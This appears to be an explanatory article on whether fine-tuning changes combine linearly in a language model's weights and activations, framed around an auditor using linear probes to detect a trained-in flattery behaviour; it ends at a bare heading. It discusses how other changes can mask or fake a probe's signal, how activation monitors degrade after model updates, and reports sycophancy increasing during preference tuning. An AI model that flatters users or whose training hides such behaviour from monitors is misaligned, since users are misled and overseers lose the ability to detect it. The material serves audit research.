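# Do the changes made by fine-tuning add up linearly in a model's weights and activations?

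## Fine-tuning changes, activations and probes

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network after an initial, general round of training. A developer trains a general language model on a smaller set of examples to change its behavior, such as making it follow instructions, write better code, or decline certain requests. Most language models in public use have many such changes at once. The changes add up if their joint effect equals the sum of the effects each would have had alone. Whether this holds matters to people who combine fine-tuned models, and to people who inspect a model for one change while others are present.

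Suppose a company trains a model to flatter its users, write tersely and refuse medical questions. An auditor suspects the flattery and has a detector that looks for it in a model's internal state, but she built the detector on another copy of the model that she trained only to flatter. (Auditing researchers call such deliberately altered models "model organisms".) Will her detector work on the company's model?

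### Weights and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a series of layers. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes, and they stay the same for every input. The activations are the intermediate results, which the model computes anew for each input.

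Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the activations of most interest form the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step at layer ℓ as

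h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Δ_attention + Δ_feed-forward

where the attention part brings in information from other tokens and the feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately. These plus signs invite a mistake. The outputs of successive layers do add up within one model. It doesn't follow that the effects of two fine-tuning runs add up, because each layer computes its contribution from whatever is already in the stream, and that computation is not linear.

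Fine-tuning acts on the weights. Full fine-tuning may move every one of them, so the change contains as many numbers as the model itself. A popular cheaper method comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns). The layer then computes

h = W₀x + BAx

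The product BA has the same shape as W₀, but its rank is at most r, so it can change the layer's output in at most r independent directions. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough in GPT-3, where the full rank is 12,288.

With either method, subtracting the starting model's weights, θ_pre, from the fine-tuned weights, θ_ft, gives the change. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) named this difference a task vector, τ = θ_ft − θ_pre, in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Anyone with τ can add a scaled copy of it, λτ, to a model of the same architecture. Adding it to the starting model with λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model.

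The activation shift, δ = h_ft − h_base, is the corresponding difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations at the same layer and token of the same text. A pair of models has one task vector but a different activation shift for every token of every input. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 model organisms and averaged these shifts over 10,000 samples of general text, using the first five tokens and the middle layer. Although this text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, the average shift often revealed what the model had been fine-tuned on. Adding that shift to the activations while the model answered unrelated chat prompts produced text resembling the fine-tuning data.

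The paper tentatively attributes the traces to overfitting on data that all share one theme. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of them. An auditor may therefore find a much weaker trace in a model trained on flattery alongside many other things than in one trained only to flatter.

### Steering vectors and probes

A steering vector is also a difference of activations, but it compares two sets of inputs in one model, whereas the activation shift compares two models on one input. The method that *Selective Steering* (2026) calls the most established takes the difference between the mean activations at one layer on prompts where some feature is present and on prompts where it is absent. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) built each vector from pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differed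 only in the answer letter at the end, then added it to the residual stream while the model generated its reply. Llama 2 praised a user's proposal to eat nothing but dessert when the sycophancy vector was added, and advised against it when the vector was subtracted.

A linear probe classifies activations without changing them. In the notation of *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), the probe takes an activation vector x, which has 4,096 entries in the open model Llama-3.1-8B, and computes the score w · x + b. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the offset b, and a score above zero counts as a yes. The score depends only on the part of x that lies along w, so a change to x perpendicular to w, however large, does not affect it.

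The auditor can build her probe by feeding the same prompts to the original model and to her flattering copy, labelling each activation by the model it came from, and fitting w and b to tell the two apart. Many published probes use the same arithmetic but label the activations by type of input, such as harmful and harmless requests.

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If further training raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC don't change, but negative examples may now score above the threshold of zero and be classified as positive. An auditor who needs a verdict on a single model therefore has to consider the threshold as well as the ranking.

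The last tool is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors from different image-recognition tasks mostly have a cosine similarity near 0, with the largest exceptions among related tasks such as reading digits. Such changes could still disturb one another, because perpendicular weight changes don't necessarily cause perpendicular shifts in activations. A value near 0 is also what two random directions in a space of millions of dimensions would almost always give.

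### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The changes add up" can mean at least three things about the company's model.

- Weight changes add: the original weights plus the task vectors for flattery, terseness and refusal give the weights of a model with all three behaviours.
- Activation shifts add: on any input, the shift in the model with all three changes equals the sum of the shifts in three models that each have one. This is additive composition at the level of activations, and whatever remains after subtracting the separate shifts is the interaction term.
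- One change stays readable: a fixed probe built on flattery alone still gives the right answer when terseness and refusal are also present. Flattery is then separable.

A network with two weights can show that these claims differ. The input is 1. The first layer multiplies it by u, and the second layer multiplies the result by v, so the two activations are u and uv. In the original model, both weights are 1. Flattery training raises u to 2, and terseness training raises v to 2. One possible probe subtracts 1.5 from the first activation, and another subtracts 1.5 from the second.

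| Model | u, v | Activations | Shift | Score from first activation | Score from second activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Flattery only | 2, 1 | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Terseness only | 1, 2 | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Both | 2, 2 | (2, 4) | (1, 3) | +0.5 | +2.5 |

The weight changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) add exactly to (1, 1). The separate activation shifts sum to (1, 2), but the model with both changes has a shift of (1, 3), which leaves an interaction term of (0, 1). This term appears because the second layer multiplies a number that flattery training has already enlarged. Two layers in a row are enough to produce an interaction, and real networks have other sources of it too.

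The probe on the first activation can still detect flattery. Its score is positive for both flattering models and negative for the other two, because the interaction term affects only an activation that the probe doesn't use.

The probe on the second activation does just as well on the auditor's data, which come from the original model and the flattery-only copy. But it wrongly flags the model trained only for terseness, because the terseness shift happens to lie along the direction the probe measures. That model has only one change, so the error doesn't come from an interaction between changes, and perfect additivity would not have prevented it. The auditor also can't tell from her data which probe is better, because flattery training raises both activations from 1 to 2.

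Published results show the same gaps between the claims. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) derives that adding two task vectors approximately adds the activations of the two single-task models, but only by assuming a further regularity in how activations depend on weights, which the paper tests separately. On readability, Tsatsos compared four base models with two successors of each. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the AUC of an unchanged probe moved by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set. This result is encouraging for the auditor but doesn't settle her case, because the probe detects a property of the prompt rather than a behaviour added by fine-tuning.

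Early evidence also suggests that changes can work against each other. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions about refusal and then added their refusal vector, the refusal score went down, which simple addition would not predict. They measured answers rather than activations, so the result doesn't show where the changes interact.

### How one model comes to carry several changes

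The company could have made its model by merging, which means training three copies of the original, one per behaviour, and combining their weights without further training. It could also have trained a single copy on flattery, then on terseness, then on refusal. Or it could have mixed all the examples together and trained once.

The claim that weight changes add means something different in each case. In a merge by addition it is true by construction, and the open question is whether the resulting model behaves as hoped. For training in sequence it is true in a way that tells us very little. If θ₀ denotes the original weights and θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ the weights after each stage, then

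θ₃ − θ₀ = (θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₁) + (θ₃ − θ₂)

whatever the training did. But the terseness stage started from a model that already flattered, and it may have moved the weights quite differently from terseness training on the original. Training on everything at once produces a single change with no parts to add. Separate task vectors exist only if someone trains separate copies for comparison.

This is probably why most of the evidence on additivity comes from merging, where the experimenter has each part separately and can compare the parts with the whole. Most released models, however, get their behaviours from a sequence of stages, each of which is itself a mixture. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model family, describes supervised fine-tuning on example replies, then preference tuning on pairs of better and worse replies, then reinforcement learning. *Where does output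 diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the supervised stage of the 7-billion-parameter chat model started from a checkpoint that had already learned to write out long reasoning, rather than from the base model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists the 2.1 million examples in the supervised data, which include about 302,000 chat conversations, 137,000 exercises in following precise instructions and several collections of mathematics problems.

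Later training stages also build on earlier ones by design. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), an overview of the field, describes preference tuning as adjusting the ranking of behaviours that supervised training has already made available. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with its user more than doubled during preference tuning, and that the increase persisted through reinforcement learning. Yet 125,000 of the preference pairs simply ranked a large model's reply above a small model's, without targeting sycophancy. There is a task vector for the whole preference-tuning stage, but no separate one for sycophancy.

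Some released models do involve merging. *Command A* (2025) describes a model for business use and calls merging separately trained domain experts a core feature of its training pipeline. The small models in *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) go through a final stage that combines candidate models. *EngGPT2* (2026) is a weaker example because the two merged checkpoints come from successive stages of one pipeline and were not trained separately for different behaviours.

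In 2026 it has become common for developers to train specialist models separately and then have one student model learn from all of them. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, including ones for safety and human preference, *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines an agentic expert with an alignment expert. In all three, the student writes its own replies, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. Nobody adds the specialists' weights to the student's, so the student's weights change only through learning everything together. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tries to avoid that training by going back to fusing weights, which requires solving one linear equation per layer.

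What the auditor can learn from her flattering copy depends on how the company made its model. If the company merged models, it has its own flattery-only model, and that model's task vector is part of the weights she is inspecting. If the company trained in sequence or on a mixture, her copy is only a stand-in, and a probe's success on merged models is indirect evidence that hers will work.

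## What a probe trained on one change needs

The auditor computes the score w · h + b from the model's activations h in the same way however the company made the model. To know when she can trust the score, she has to separate flattery's contribution from the contribution of everything else.

### Splitting the score

Call the flattery training change A and the other changes B₁ to Bₙ. On an input x, the combined model's activation is

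h(x) = h₀(x) + δ_A(x) + δ₁(x) + … + δₙ(x) + ε(x)

where h₀ is the original model's activation, each δ is the shift from one change alone, and ε is the interaction term, so the equation holds whether or not the shifts add. If the company trained in sequence or on a mixture, ε also absorbs any difference between the auditor's stand-in copies and the company's own training.

Taking the dot product with w and adding b splits the score in the same way:

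s(x) = s_A(x) + D(x)

D(x) = w · δ₁(x) + … + w · δₙ(x) + w · ε(x)

Here s_A(x) is the score that the same input gets in the flattery-only copy, and D(x) is the disturbance from everything else. If s_A is +5, the verdict stays "yes" as long as D is above −5, so a disturbance of +40 does no harm. In a model without flattery, the score might start at −5, and a disturbance of +40 would wrongly change the verdict to "yes", so D must stay below +5. The auditor doesn't know which kind of model she has, so she needs D to be smaller than 5 in either direction. This distance of 5 between the undisturbed score and the threshold is the probe's margin.

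Dividing w and b by the length of w doesn't change the probe's classifications, so we can assume w has length 1. Each term w · δᵢ is then the length of the shift δᵢ times its cosine with w. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) defines the "probe-invisible subspace" as all the directions along which every probe in a given set scores zero. For one probe on 4,096-dimensional activations, that subspace has 4,095 dimensions, but a short shift along the remaining direction, w, can reverse the classification.

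### Ranking prompts inside one model

Many probes in practical use sort prompts inside a single model, for example harmful from benign ones. For a harmful prompt x and a benign prompt y that the probe originally ranked correctly, the order survives if

D(y) − D(x) < s_A(x) − s_A(y)

where s_A now stands for the score before the other changes. Any part of the disturbance that is the same for both prompts cancels. It's therefore useful to split each shift into its average over all inputs, which is the common shift, and the deviation from that average on each input, which is the input-dependent shift. A common shift can therefore spoil only the threshold, not the AUC.

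Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes for harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then replaced the model with a later public version while keeping the probe and threshold fixed. In the worst case, the step from the Mistral-7B base model to its instruction-tuned version, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell by only 0.0058. The AUC changed by no more than that in any of the 18 combinations of update and dataset, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by more than half in one.

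It is less clear how often this happens. Eight of those eleven cases come from a group of nine chosen without a written rule. Shire and Kim chose the other nine by a rule they set before scoring anything, and only three of those moved that far. The two groups also differ in the kind of update and in how the models received the prompts.

The false-positive rate is easy to correct if the deployer has kept some benign prompts. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 of them through the updated model and reset the threshold using the new scores, which brought the rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cases of the first group. The reset doesn't restore lost detection. After the Mistral update, the recalibrated probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update.

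A shift of the same size for every input doesn't fully explain these results. Shire and Kim examined 120 combinations of layer, update and dataset in which the false-positive rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5. Moving all the old benign scores by the change in their mean reproduced the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in only 32 combinations. Letting the spread of the scores change as well raised that number to 103. So the shifts must have varied between inputs, but in a way that mostly stretched or compressed the scores, which preserves their order.

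Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, make an assumption that would produce exactly this pattern. They suppose that training a trait into a model shifts each activation by roughly

c (h · μ) μ

where μ is a length-1 direction for the trait and c is a positive constant. The change amplifies whatever amount of the trait direction the activation already contains. If the probe's w equals μ, every w · h is multiplied by 1 + c and the ranking is unchanged. If w merely overlaps with μ, the probe's score gains a term that depends on how much of another trait each prompt evokes, and this can change the order. Ma and colleagues derive theorems from the assumption but don't measure whether real fine-tuning obeys it.

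Input-dependent shifts sometimes damage the ranking. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze four kinds of probe on two instruction-tuned models and then fine-tuned the models with LoRA. The median probe lost 0.037 of AUC, and 43% lost at least 0.05. Probes for personal information were far more fragile than probes for refusal. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the distinctions were still present in the activations but were less well aligned with w. In Shire and Kim's LoRA runs, the median loss was only about 0.009. Shire and Kim can't explain the gap, because the two studies differ in model, data, task and amount of training.

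A formula from Tsatsos's appendix shows why the AUC is such a forgiving measure. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, then

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where d′ is the distance between the class means divided by the spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the means are +5 and −5 and the spread is 2.5. Then d′ is 4, the AUC is 0.998, and about 2% of prompts fall on the wrong side of zero. Now add an independent disturbance to each prompt, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The spread grows to √(2.5² + 5²) ≈ 5.6 and the AUC falls to 0.90, which still looks respectable. But 19% of prompts are now on the wrong side of zero.

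### Deciding whether a model carries the change

The auditor's problem is harder because she wants one verdict about the company's model, rather than a way to sort prompts within it. She would probably average the scores over many prompts and check whether the average is above zero. The signal she is looking for is a common shift along w, like the one flattery training produced in her copy. If terseness training also produces a common shift along w, she will mistake it for flattery, which is the error the probe on the second activation produced in the two-weight network. A common shift in the opposite direction would hide real flattery.

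Averaging over more prompts reduces the input-dependent disturbance but leaves the common shift unchanged. If the disturbance has a standard deviation of 5 and varies independently between prompts, averaging over 1,000 prompts reduces the standard deviation to about 0.16.

A deployer can reset a threshold on prompts known to be benign, but the auditor can't do the equivalent without the company's help. She would need a model that has all the company's other changes but is known to lack flattery. If the company merged separately trained models, it could make one for her by leaving out the flattery task vector, but if it trained in sequence or on a mixture, it would have to train again.

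Common shifts do occur in practice. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found one in model organisms by averaging the shift on unrelated text. We know this shift affects what the models compute because removing it made them worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and better at predicting unrelated text.

Shifts also depend on the input. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The activations shifted roughly three to five times as far on prompts from the game as on neutral prompts. The auditor therefore has some control over the disturbance through her choice of prompts. Medical questions would probably bring out the full shift from the refusal training, so she should leave them out of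 her test. But neutral prompts may weaken the flattery shift too. Her best prompts are ones that invite flattery and are unrelated to the company's other training, as far as she can guess what that was.

### How the disturbance grows with the number of changes

The company's model has two changes besides flattery, but a released model may have dozens. Whether a probe still works with that many depends mostly on whether their contributions point in the same direction. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the activations have 4,096 dimensions, w has length 1, and the margin is 5. Each other change moves the activation by a distance of 10, and for now the changes don't interact.

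If the shifts point in random directions, their cosines with w average zero and have a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or 1/64. Each change then contributes about 10/64 ≈ 0.16, with a random sign. Random contributions partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of their number. The typical disturbance from fifty changes is about 0.16 × √50 ≈ 1.1, well inside the margin of 5. It reaches 5 only at about 1,000 changes. To keep the chance of losing a correct "yes" to about 2%, an auditor can allow only about 250 changes, where the margin is twice the typical disturbance.

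If instead every shift has a cosine of 0.1 with w, each contributes exactly 1 and the contributions don't cancel, so five changes use up the margin.

Even a much smaller shared cosine can matter. If it is 0.005, a third of the typical random cosine, each change contributes a constant 0.05 on top of its random part. You couldn't distinguish this from chance by measuring one change, but the constant parts add up to 5 after 100 changes rather than 1,000. The table gives the typical size of each source of disturbance on its own. Its last two columns assume an interaction of 0.01 for every pair of changes.

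| Other changes | Random directions | Shared cosine 0.005 | Shared cosine 0.1 | Pairs, random signs | Pairs, same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 50 | 0.35 | 12 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 5 | 100 | 0.7 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 50 | 1,000 | 7 | 5,000 |

The estimate for random directions may also understate the disturbance, since it treats all 4,096 dimensions as equally available. Ma and colleagues note that variation in high-dimensional data often concentrates in far fewer dimensions. If the probe and the shifts all lay within the same 100 dimensions, the typical random cosine would be 1/√100 = 0.1, and each change would contribute about 1. Because the signs would still be random, the typical disturbance from 25 changes would be 5.

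Shire and Kim's measurements suggest that only some real changes behave like random directions. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and separately on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They then compared each average shift in activations on benign prompts with the direction of their harmfulness probe. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions had an average absolute cosine of 0.012 with the probe, with 95% of the values between about 0.0005 and 0.035. After 400 training steps, the cosine was −0.003 for the Alpaca shift and +0.046 for the safety shift. Their lengths were 16 and 25, respectively, measured in standard deviations of the activations.

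Multiplying length by cosine gives a movement along the probe of about −0.05 for Alpaca and about 1.2 for the safety data. The safety shift was about one and a half times as long as the Alpaca shift, but it moved the probe's score more than twenty times as far. Five changes of that size would exceed the example's margin of 5, but that margin is invented, and Shire and Kim didn't combine the changes. Each result also comes from a single training run.

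These figures make sense if changes related to the probed property overlap with the probe more than unrelated changes do. The auditor might then worry little about training for terseness but a lot about training for warmth or agreeableness. Ma and colleagues list correlated trait directions as a limitation of their method, since shifting one trait may partly shift others.

### Counting the interactions

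The interaction term can grow faster than the separate shifts because it comes from combinations of changes, which increase in number faster than the changes themselves. Fifty changes form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. (This leaves out the 50 pairs that flattery forms with them.) Suppose each pair moves the score by 0.01, a sixteenth of what one random change contributes. If all the pairs move it in the same direction, they add up to about 12, more than twice the margin. If their signs are random, they add up to 0.01 × √1,225 = 0.35, which the auditor can ignore.

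If the interactions all have the same sign, their total grows roughly with the square of the number of changes and reaches the margin at about 32 changes. If their signs are random, the total grows only in proportion to the number of changes, but it still reaches the margin at about 700, earlier than the separate random contributions do. In an experiment with two changes, a researcher could easily dismiss an interaction of 0.01 as noise, even though such interactions would dominate at fifty changes.

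Counting pairs is a reasonable start if the departures from linearity are small. Ma and colleagues assume that a trait's score responds linearly to a shift δ, with an error of at most a constant times |δ|². When δ is a sum of several shifts, squaring it produces one cross term for each pair. If fifty shifts have equal length, |δ|² is 50 times that of one shift when they are perpendicular and 2,500 times when they all point the same way. So in their model, alignment between changes increases both the possible error and the direct contributions. But their assumption covers only how a trait's score depends on activations, and the auditor's interaction term arises from how activations depend on weights. Fifty changes also form 19,600 triples, which are safe to leave out only if their effects are much smaller still.

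### What to measure

All four unknowns in the example can be measured, given enough models. An auditor can find a change's overlap with her probe by training a copy with only that change, averaging its activation shift over many prompts and taking the dot product with w. The overall similarity of two models' activations is a poor substitute for this measurement. Shire and Kim compared Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B using a standard similarity index that equals 1 when representations match perfectly. The index was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the fixed threshold flagged about three times as many benign prompts.

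Detecting the shared component takes many changes, because it is an average across changes. In the example, the random part of each contribution has a standard deviation of 0.16, so the average over n changes has a standard error of 0.16/√n. Distinguishing a shared contribution of 0.05 from zero would take about 40 separately trained changes. Measuring input-dependence takes no extra models, because the auditor can compute w · δᵢ(x) for each prompt and check how much it varies and whether it differs systematically between the prompts she wants to tell apart.

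For the interaction between two changes B and C, she needs the original model, a copy with each change and a copy with both:

w · (h_BC − h_B − h_C + h₀)

Doing this for all 1,225 pairs would mean training 1,225 additional models. A test that needs fewer models compares the combined model with the sum of the single changes. For flattery and fifty other changes, it takes 53 models: the original, the combined one and 51 copies with one change each. This test measures the total interaction in that one combination. It doesn't show whether the pairwise interactions mostly have the same sign, so she can't use it to predict what a fifty-second change would do.

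## How weight changes become activation shifts

So far the auditor has taken the activation shifts and the interaction term as given, but both result from changes to the weights. To predict them, she needs to know what shift each task vector causes on its own, and why two task vectors applied together can cause a shift that differs from the sum of their separate shifts.

### Small changes add

Take one token of one input and one layer, and treat the activation h as a function of the weights θ. For a small change τ to the original weights θ₀,

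h(θ₀ + τ) ≈ h(θ₀) + Jτ

J is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each entry of the activation and one column for each weight. Each number in J is the rate at which one activation entry changes as one weight changes. For Llama-3.1-8B, J would have 4,096 rows and about eight billion columns, and it would differ for every token of every input. Standard software can compute the product Jτ directly, without constructing J.

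Multiplying by a matrix preserves sums:

J(τ_A + τ_B) = Jτ_A + Jτ_B

So activation shifts add for any two task vectors that are small enough. In the earlier network with activations u and uv, J has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) when both weights are 1. J therefore predicts a shift of (1, 1) for the flattery change (1, 0) and a shift of (0, 1) for the terseness change (0, 1). Both predictions are exact. Their sum is (1, 2), but applying both changes together shifts the activations by (1, 3), and the difference of (0, 1) is the interaction term.

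With the same numbers, perpendicular task vectors cause overlapping shifts. The weight changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a dot product of 0, but the shifts they cause, (1, 1) and (0, 1), have a dot product of 1.

How small a change must be for the approximation to hold depends on the network. *Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels* (Dayi and Chen, 2024) studies a two-layer network in which the approximation becomes accurate as a rank-one change shrinks and fails once the change is about as large as the original weight matrix. The paper also cites tests on language models in which the approximation described some fine-tuning tasks poorly.

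*Watch Where You Linearize* (2026) multiplies a Jacobian J by task B's vector to predict how adding that vector will change a model's outputs on task A, before anyone builds the merged model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the prediction also depends on which weights are used to compute J. Predictions from different weights diverge at the very beginning of fine-tuning, when the response to task B's vector changes direction but barely changes size. If the auditor computes the effect of terseness training on the original model, she may get the wrong answer for a model that already flatters.

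### The leading interaction

This dependence of one change's effect on another change is what the next order of the expansion measures. It's easiest to follow for a single number, such as the probe's score s on one input. Let g be the gradient of the score with respect to the weights and M its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how the effect of each weight changes as every other weight moves. Then

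s(θ₀ + τ) ≈ s(θ₀) + g · τ + ½ τᵀMτ

If τ is the sum of two task vectors, the last term becomes

½ τ_AᵀMτ_A + ½ τ_BᵀMτ_B + τ_AᵀMτ_B

The terms that contain only one task vector also appear when that change is made alone. Because of them, doubling a change doesn't exactly double its effect, but they don't prevent the effects of different changes from adding. Only the cross term τ_AᵀMτ_B requires both changes, so it is the leading interaction.

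*When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) separates these two kinds of nonlinearity experimentally. It varies the strength of two task vectors, separately and together, and compares the merged model's outputs with a prediction built from the single-vector runs. All eight sign predictions the paper made in advance for unseen task pairs were correct. The measured interaction depends on the prompts, as expected, since the Hessian differs for every input.

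An exact formula exists as well. *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?* (2026) shows that the interaction equals the average of τ_AᵀMτ_B over all the models that contain some fraction of each change, from none to all of it. If k is the greatest curvature M reaches anywhere in that region, the interaction is at most

k |τ_A| |τ_B|

The paper states this for the loss on a task, but the derivation works for any number that depends smoothly enough on the weights, including a probe's score. Halving both task vectors roughly halves their separate effects and divides this upper limit by four. This is one reason changes that add well at low strength may stop adding when a developer scales them up.

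Perpendicular task vectors can still interact, because M stands between them in the formula. For the activation uv in the two-weight network, M has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, so the cross term for (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 1, the interaction that the first-order calculation missed.

### Where interactions come from

Small examples show how the parts of a network produce interactions. In each row below, A and B are two fine-tuning changes, and the "sum" column adds their separate effects to the original value.

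| Part of the network | Original | A only | B only | Sum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers in a row | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.21 |
| ReLU unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Gated unit | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Normalisation | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.31 |

Consider two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, where flattery training changes W₁ and terseness training changes W₂. The output is

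(W₂ + ΔW₂)(W₁ + ΔW₁)x = W₂W₁x + W₂ΔW₁x + ΔW₂W₁x + ΔW₂ΔW₁x

The product ΔW₂ΔW₁x appears only when both changes are present. If both changes altered the same matrix, the layer would compute (W + Δ_A + Δ_B)x, a plain sum.

The products matter more in deeper networks. Suppose ten changes each raise the weight of a different layer from 1 to 1.1. For an input of 1, adding their separate effects gives an output of 2, but the real output is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59. The 45 products of two changes account for 0.45 of the difference, and products of three or more account for the other 0.14. The effect is milder in a transformer, because each layer adds its result to the residual stream instead of multiplying the whole stream.

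A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the input is −1 and two weight changes each add 0.8. Either change alone raises the input to −0.2, so the unit stays off. Both together raise it to 0.6, and the unit outputs 0.6. The derivatives at −1 don't reveal this interaction, because the slope and curvature of the output are both zero there and the interaction comes from the kink at 0. An auditor who computed J and M on the original model would therefore predict no effect from either change or from the pair.

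The sign of such an interaction depends on whether the changes push in the same direction. If the input starts at 0.5 and one change adds 0.8 while the other subtracts 0.8, the separate outputs are 1.3 and 0. Their shifts, +0.8 and −0.5, sum to +0.3, but when both changes are applied they cancel and the output stays at 0.5. The interaction is therefore −0.3, compared with +0.6 when both changes pushed upwards. Related changes that push many of the same units the same way may therefore produce interactions that don't cancel each other, though later layers can flip the sign of each unit's contribution.

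Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use gated units instead of plain ReLUs, as *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains. A gated unit computes two numbers from its input, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other, so two changes can multiply inside a single layer. In the table, A raises the gate from 0.5 to 1 and B raises the other factor from 2 to 3.

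Most transformers normalise the copy of the residual stream that each layer reads, which means they rescale the vector to a standard length. Suppose the original vector is (0, 3, 0), and that flattery training adds 4 to the first entry and terseness training adds 12 to the third. With flattery training alone, the vector is (4, 3, 0), which has length 5, so dividing by the length makes the first entry 0.8. With both changes, the vector is (4, 3, 12), which has length 13, and the first entry falls to 4/13 ≈ 0.31.

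A probe that reads the first entry of the normalised vector, with a threshold of 0.4, would then miss the flattery. The auditor couldn't have found this problem by testing the terseness change on its own, because terseness alone wouldn't have moved the probe's score. A probe that reads the vector before normalisation would still find the full 4, which may be a reason to place probes there, although every later layer receives the shrunken version.

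### Why training order matters

The analysis so far treats both task vectors as fixed. When the company trains in sequence, however, the first stage also changes what the model learns in the second. Two steps of gradient descent are enough to show this.

Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two training losses at the original weights, H_A and H_B the Hessians of those losses, and η the step size. A step on A moves the weights to θ₀ − ηg_A. At that new point, the gradient of B is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. Taking a step on B from there gives

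θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

In the opposite order, the last term is η²H_A g_B. Subtracting leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

*The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) proves this for losses with three continuous derivatives, and *Commutator Memory* (2026) gives the remaining error as proportional to η³. The expression in brackets is a Lie bracket, which measures how much the result of two movements depends on their order. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) explains that the second task's update starts from weights that the first task has already changed.

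A single weight that starts at 0 gives a simple example. Flattery training pulls it towards 1 with the loss ½(θ − 1)², and terseness training pulls it towards −1 with the loss ½(θ + 1)². With a step size of 0.1, a flattery step moves the weight to 0.1. The terseness gradient there is 1.1, up from 1 at the start, so a terseness step then moves the weight to −0.01. The opposite order ends at +0.01. The formula gives exactly this difference between the first result and the second, 0.01 × (−1 − 1) = −0.02.

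The small gap of 0.02 grows with more training because every step of one stage interacts with every step of the other. With ten steps on each loss, the weight ends at −0.42 when terseness comes last and at +0.42 when flattery does. A smaller step size doesn't remove the gap if the developer takes proportionally more steps.

Getting the same result in both orders doesn't prove that the changes add. Suppose both losses pull a weight from 0 towards 1. Each step alone moves it by 0.1, so the sum is 0.2, but taking both steps in either order moves it by 0.19, because the second step starts closer to 1. The Lie bracket is zero here, but η²H_B g_A is not. A zero bracket also removes only the leading term of the difference between the two orders, as *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* cautions.

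After one step, the auditor's terseness-only copy has a task vector of −ηg_B, while the company's terseness stage, which started from a flattering model, contributed −ηg_B + η²H_B g_A. The extra η²H_B g_A, multiplied by J to give the activation shift, is the part of the interaction term that arises because her copy only approximates the company's terseness stage. Developers usually train with more elaborate optimisers than plain gradient descent, so the exact expression would differ, but the later stage would still start from weights that the earlier stage had changed.

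### Useful directions move during training

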